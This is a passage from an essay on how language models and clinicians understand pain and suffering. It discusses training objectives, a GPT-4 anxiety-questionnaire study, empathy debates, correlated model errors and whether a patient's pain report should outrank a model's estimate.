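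| Power to ask again | Yes, if there is time | None in training; can ask a user | Costs accuracy, because asking works better than imagining |
| Sight of the body | Yes | Not from text | Costs little with articulate people, a lot with those who can't speak |
| Knowledge of outcomes | Partial | Some accounts include the ending; seldom learns what happened to a user | Leaves mistakes undiscovered |
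| Correction by the sufferer | Possible at every meeting | Rare in training; seldom lasts beyond a conversation | Lets a wrong impression persist |
| Own pain as a reference | Nearly always some | None that anyone has established | Spares projection, costs material for imagining |
| Change through exposure | Numbness, caution or skill | No lasting change in ordinary use | Spares fatigue, costs learning on the job |
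| Responsibility for the person | Answers to patient, employer and regulator | Only people and organisations can answer for it | Leaves the patient unsure whom to hold to account |

The number of accounts matters less than it seems. In the earlier example of a helper who predicts a client's distress after a job loss, the first twenty accounts removed nearly all the error that any number of accounts could remove. A very large collection is more useful for rare cases. A nurse may meet one person with a particular disease in her career, while a model may have trained on hundreds of posts by people who have it.

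Overhearing has advantages too. Agi Rubin wrote things in her diary that she didn't tell people she met in the United States, and patients may write more frankly to fellow sufferers than they speak to doctors. When people address a model directly, they may tell it more or less than they would tell a person. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues) cites research in which people disclosed more to virtual agents because they worried less about being judged. But *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) cites studies in which patients first dropped hints and explained only if the doctor seemed to respond. One such hint was an anxious remark that a headache kept coming back, and a model that receives typed words can't detect the tone of a remark like that.

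The loss of correction is probably more serious. The people who rate a model's answers in post-training are seldom the people in trouble, and they can mistake agreement for understanding. If a user tells a model that it has misjudged her, its next reply may be better, but the next user won't benefit unless the developer later trains on the conversation. Meyerend, by contrast, could change what she expected of her next patient after the woman with ALS called her daughter.

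A model's inability to feel pain may matter less than people assume. People born unable to feel pain could still read it in faces, though they judged injuries less well, and listeners who had been through something similar were no more accurate than others. *Talk, Listen, Connect* (Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr, 2025) compared how much empathy people and GPT-4o reported for students' stories about the best and worst events of their lives. Having had a similar experience influenced people's ratings more than the model's. GPT-4o's ratings were also higher on average (3.6 out of 5, against 3.2) and more uniform. A model may therefore be more even-handed, but these ratings don't measure whether it understood the storyteller.

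Written tests may be unable to show what a model lacks here. Trott points out in *Language models and the ineffable* that a test of a text-only model has to put whatever it tests into words. If some part of pain can't be put into words, no such test can reveal whether the model has grasped it. Fluency isn't conclusive either, because colour-blind people have passed as having normal colour vision.

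### Predicting the text, whoever wrote it

During pretraining, a model receives a penalty of −ln p for each piece of text, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Training lowers the average penalty. The formula does not depend on who wrote the text or whether it is true.

Suppose that 100 passages describe the same kind of period pain and then call it either "severe" or "mild". Clinicians wrote 60 of them and call the pain severe in 12. Patients wrote the other 40 and call it severe in 36. If the model can't tell who is writing and gives "severe" a probability of p, its average penalty is

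−[0.48 ln p + 0.52 ln(1 − p)]

which is lowest when p = 0.48. The best prediction is therefore a blend of the two groups' views, in proportion to how much each group wrote.

If the wording shows whether a clinician or a patient is writing, the model can give "severe" a probability of 20% in a clinician's note and 90% in a patient's post, which lowers the average penalty from 0.69 to 0.43. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for distinguishing clinicians' writing from patients', but not for working out which group is right. The model learns both how women describe the pain and how doctors dismiss it. Which it reproduces may depend on whether a question reads like a medical chart or a forum post.

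Women with mild pain have less reason to post about it, so neither percentage is the true share of women with severe pain. Most hospital records are private, so a general model probably trains on few of them. But clinicians also write textbooks, case reports and forum posts, and some developers train medical models directly on records.

A medical student learns from both sources too. She may pick up "claims" and "insists" from senior doctors' notes, but she also meets the woman who can't get out of bed. Trott quotes the literary scholar Elaine Scarry, who wrote that someone who doesn't feel the pain may keep "the astonishing freedom of denying its existence". People who denied others' pain wrote some of the text that models learn from. Post-training can make their views less likely to appear in an answer, but it doesn't usually involve checking those views with anyone in pain.

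### Why a model does not tire

Hearing a thousand accounts of cancer may change a nurse, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. The model therefore can't wear down or learn from these conversations, as a nurse might over a career. Some products do keep information from earlier conversations, usually by saving notes and adding them to later prompts.

The text in a prompt changes a model's answers. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire about how anxious a person feels at the moment. It has 20 items, such as "I am tense", each scored from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 when given only the questionnaire. In a person, that score would mean little or no anxiety.

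The researchers then placed a first-person account of a traumatic event, about 300 words long, before each item. The average rose to 67.8, well into the range for high anxiety. It was lowest after an account of a road accident (61.6) and highest after one of a military trauma (77.2). Adding a relaxation exercise after the account lowered the average to 44.4. (The 25 scores they list average 45.3, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Neutral text produced lower scores than any of the traumatic accounts.

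Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor and write that language models clearly can't experience emotions as humans do. The scores may also simply reflect training to continue text. The model had just processed a frightened person's first-person story, and the next statement began "I am", so it may well have answered as the narrator would. The neutral text doesn't rule this out, because it contained no frightened narrator for the model to imitate. GPT-4 can also produce anxious language when told to. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, it wrote many more negative messages when researchers instructed it to act anxious.

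The experiment also isn't evidence of fatigue, because the researchers sent each item in a separate prompt and repeated the whole account every time, so nothing built up from one item to the next. Without the account, GPT-4 should have scored about 31 again, whereas a nurse can't choose to forget what she heard yesterday. The study didn't test whether GPT-4's judgments got worse, though Ben-Zion and colleagues cite earlier work in which anxiety-inducing prompts increased its biases. They tested only one model, which OpenAI has since replaced, and the University of Zurich notes that the effect in longer conversations is unknown.

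If earlier text in a conversation distorts a model's judgment, a hospital can start a new conversation for each patient. That would keep a terrible case from making the next one look mild, the effect that videos of intense pain had on Grégoire's participants. Doctors rarely get a fresh start between patients. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* attributes much of doctors' apparent lack of empathy to working conditions such as paperwork and short consultations. If that is right, comparisons between doctors and models partly measure the doctors' workload.

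### Lasting records of harm

Some researchers think an AI system's actions should have lasting effects on it. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) called for "artificially vulnerable" AI, arguing that systems with only cognitive empathy would behave like sociopaths. Mopgar (2026), in *Emotional Cost Functions for AI Safety*, proposes giving agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) a permanent record of irreversible consequences. After a loss, the model writes a first-person account of what the loss means, and software adds this account to every later prompt.

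Mopgar tested the idea partly in a trading simulation. Agents that received their past losses as numbers refused a reasonable investment about 90% of the time. Agents that received them as a personal story accepted it 90% to 100% of the time, while staying wary of riskier ones. These were small simulations by one independent researcher, so they show only that the idea may be worth testing further.

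The record is more like a diary than a change of character, because the weights stay the same and deleting the text restores the original agent. The record could also encourage projection. In another of Mopgar's simulations, an agent given a second agent's history brought details about two earlier people, Elena and Mark, into its notes on a third, Sam. A nurse who is still thinking about her last patient may take more care with the next one but may also confuse their needs.

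### Whether empathy requires feeling

Montemayor and colleagues argue that no technical progress could give AI the empathy that patients need. They define clinical empathy as imagining, with emotion as a guide, what a moment feels like to a particular patient. They accept that AI may become good at cognitive empathy. But in their account, a doctor who empathises with a frightened man finds herself responding to his fear, and her response draws her attention to what matters to him. She does not infer his fear by studying his face and comparing it with her own when she is afraid. They think a system that can only infer feelings would resemble a psychopath, who may read people well without caring about them.

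Montemayor and colleagues also cite evidence that patients disclose more, follow treatment better and cope better with a cancer diagnosis when they sense that their doctor is emotionally with them. This evidence concerns what patients perceive, so it leaves open whether a doctor needs real feelings to give that impression or whether a convincing performance may work as well. They weaken their case when they write that the provider of empathy "needs no qualitative states", meaning that she doesn't have to feel anything in particular. Their case then rests mainly on the claim that AI has no intention to help and so could help only by accident. But a system that detected fear in thousands of patients would hardly be doing so by accident, whether or not it had intentions.

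Perry's *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) puts more weight on what recipients believe. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) describes Perry's two explanations for why people value kind words less once they know a machine produced them. The first is that people no longer sense that anyone shares their pain. The second is that the words took no time or emotional effort, so they don't show that the recipient matters to anyone. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that human empathy helps people judge how close a relationship is and whether the other person will stand by them later. A nurse who stays with a dying man for an hour after her shift gives him that kind of evidence.

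Rubin and colleagues found that people valued AI-written replies about their own emotional situations more, and felt better after reading them, when a label credited the replies to a human. The result held across different models, reply lengths and delays. Participants also valued a "human" reply less if they suspected that AI had helped to write it. Some were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

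The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling or care, and the AI label apparently mattered less when a reply mainly showed understanding. This fits Perry's view that people want someone to share their feelings, but it isn't evidence that a model misunderstands them.

Inzlicht and colleagues set aside whether AI can really empathise and argue that its expressions of empathy could relieve suffering, because ChatGPT doesn't tire, doesn't hold back from strangers and seems to treat different groups alike. The last claim rests on their own informal tests, and the emergency cases in Omar's study showed that models can recommend different care for different groups. Inzlicht and colleagues also acknowledge that people who get used to tireless sympathy may find their friends' sympathy inadequate, and that unconditional support could encourage someone to exploit a partner.

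*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) gives some support to this optimism. Across four experiments with 556 participants, people rated AI's replies as more compassionate than human ones, including those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which were which. These participants compared different texts about someone else's experience, while those in the study by Rubin's team judged AI-written replies to their own troubles, labelled as coming from a human or an AI. The results seem to conflict, but can both be true if AI often writes more sympathetic text and people still value sympathy less when they think it comes from AI.

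Tagesson and Stenseke reply to Perry that attitudes can change. They cite an experiment in which participants who were told an AI had caring motives found it more empathetic. But the experiment shows only that people can come to believe a machine cares, and that belief would also help a company that wanted to mislead them. Their better argument is that a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doesn't recognise it, so the recipient's attitude can't be all that matters.

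Whether an AI needs to feel probably depends on the task. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* argues that requiring AI to feel is stricter than the usual standard in health care, where empathy generally means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes a care assistant, which mainly has to help, from treatments in which the patient needs to feel truly cared for. A program that alerts a nurse to severe pain needs to recognise the pain, but a lonely man who wants someone to care that he is dying may not get that from any program, however well it understands him.

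### Relying on a model's moral judgment

People increasingly treat fluent AI systems like friends or trusted experts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls this deeply problematic while it is unclear whether the systems have the capacities people attribute to them. The professions offer little precedent for deferring to people's moral judgment because they have heard many accounts of suffering. Patients reasonably defer to doctors about diagnosis, where tests and later events reveal many mistakes. But long exposure to suffering did not make clinicians reliable judges of how much pain patients were in or what treatment they would choose, even though the clinicians could have asked them.

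Moral questions are harder still, because they usually have no agreed answer to check against. In Steinhauser's survey, far more patients than doctors wanted every available treatment tried. Better information might have narrowed that gap, but it couldn't settle how much suffering an extra month of life is worth. A family could reasonably rely on a well-tested model for what patients usually say about life on a ventilator, but they would have much less reason to accept its judgment that such a life isn't worth living.

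The Hastings Center's *Artificial Empathy* argues that people develop moral reasoning through difficult conversations and encounters with suffering. If so, a model that has only processed accounts of such encounters may lack something important. But there is little evidence that such encounters improve moral judgment. Hospice workers say their work has taught them how to live, which doesn't show that they are better at deciding whose pain should come first.

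Widespread use of one model creates a further problem, because second opinions from it aren't independent. If k judgments each have errors with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Averaging estimates from four doctors whose errors are unrelated reduces the error variance to 25% of that of a single estimate. With four answers from one model, if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 85%. A family that asked the model again would then become more confident than it should. If thousands of hospitals used the model, they would also share its mistakes.

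Somebody has to answer for mistakes in care. *Why care resists coding* argues that simulated empathy lacks the sensitivity to vulnerability and accountability that care demands. A nurse who wrongly withholds morphine has to face the patient and may lose her licence. Nobody can discipline a model that way, so responsibility has to fall on the doctor who followed its advice, the hospital that bought it or the company that developed it. If each can blame the others, the patient may get no remedy.

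### Whether the patient's word should outrank the model's

In medicine, when a patient and a clinician disagree about the patient's pain, the patient's report normally outranks the clinician's estimate, even though the clinician is the expert. The best-known version of this rule comes from the American nurse Margo McCaffery, who wrote in 1968 that pain is whatever the person experiencing it says it is. Clinicians often don't follow the rule, but researchers still judge the accuracy of clinicians' estimates by comparing them with patients' reports.

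The best reason to extend the rule to models is that they, too, are outsiders to the patient's pain. Montemayor and colleagues cite the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that a man who says "My head aches" hasn't inferred this from evidence, while anyone else needs evidence to say that his head aches. A model always needs such evidence, and it has learned to interpret it partly from people who doubted patients.

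In *Assessing Pain Catastrophizing Through Free-Text Responses*, four language models scored short texts by people with chronic pain for catastrophising, which means dwelling on pain and expecting the worst. Their scores agreed strongly with human raters' scores, but much less with the patients' own reports. The scores from Gemini and Claude had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.21 with patients' answers to a questionnaire about their general tendency to catastrophise, and those from GPT and Llama had no significant relationship with it. None of the models' scores was significantly related to how intense the patients said their pain was. This last result needn't be a mistake, since someone can write calmly about severe pain, but it means that these scores can't replace a patient's own rating.

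The best argument against extending the rule is that some people's reports are missing or misleading. An unconscious man can't rate his pain, so he has no report to outrank the model's estimate. A stoical woman may say she is "fine" after a month of diary entries about lying awake in pain, and a model could detect the discrepancy that a busy doctor would miss. Clinicians' symptom records also predicted death better than patients' own reports did, so an outsider's estimate can contain information that the patient lacks.

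These are good reasons to ask a patient another question when a model's estimate differs from her rating, but weaker reasons to overrule her answer. If the model's estimate is higher than the stoical woman's, a nurse can ask her about the nights. If the estimate is lower than a patient's rating, acting on it could leave real pain untreated, and the model may have learned to give low estimates from clinicians who disbelieved similar patients.

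The rule also covers only what a person feels, not what anyone should do about it. If two patients both rate their pain at eight and only one nurse is free, she can't use the ratings to decide whom to treat first. A model could suggest starting with the patient who has waited longer, but the nurse would have to judge whether that was a good enough reason.
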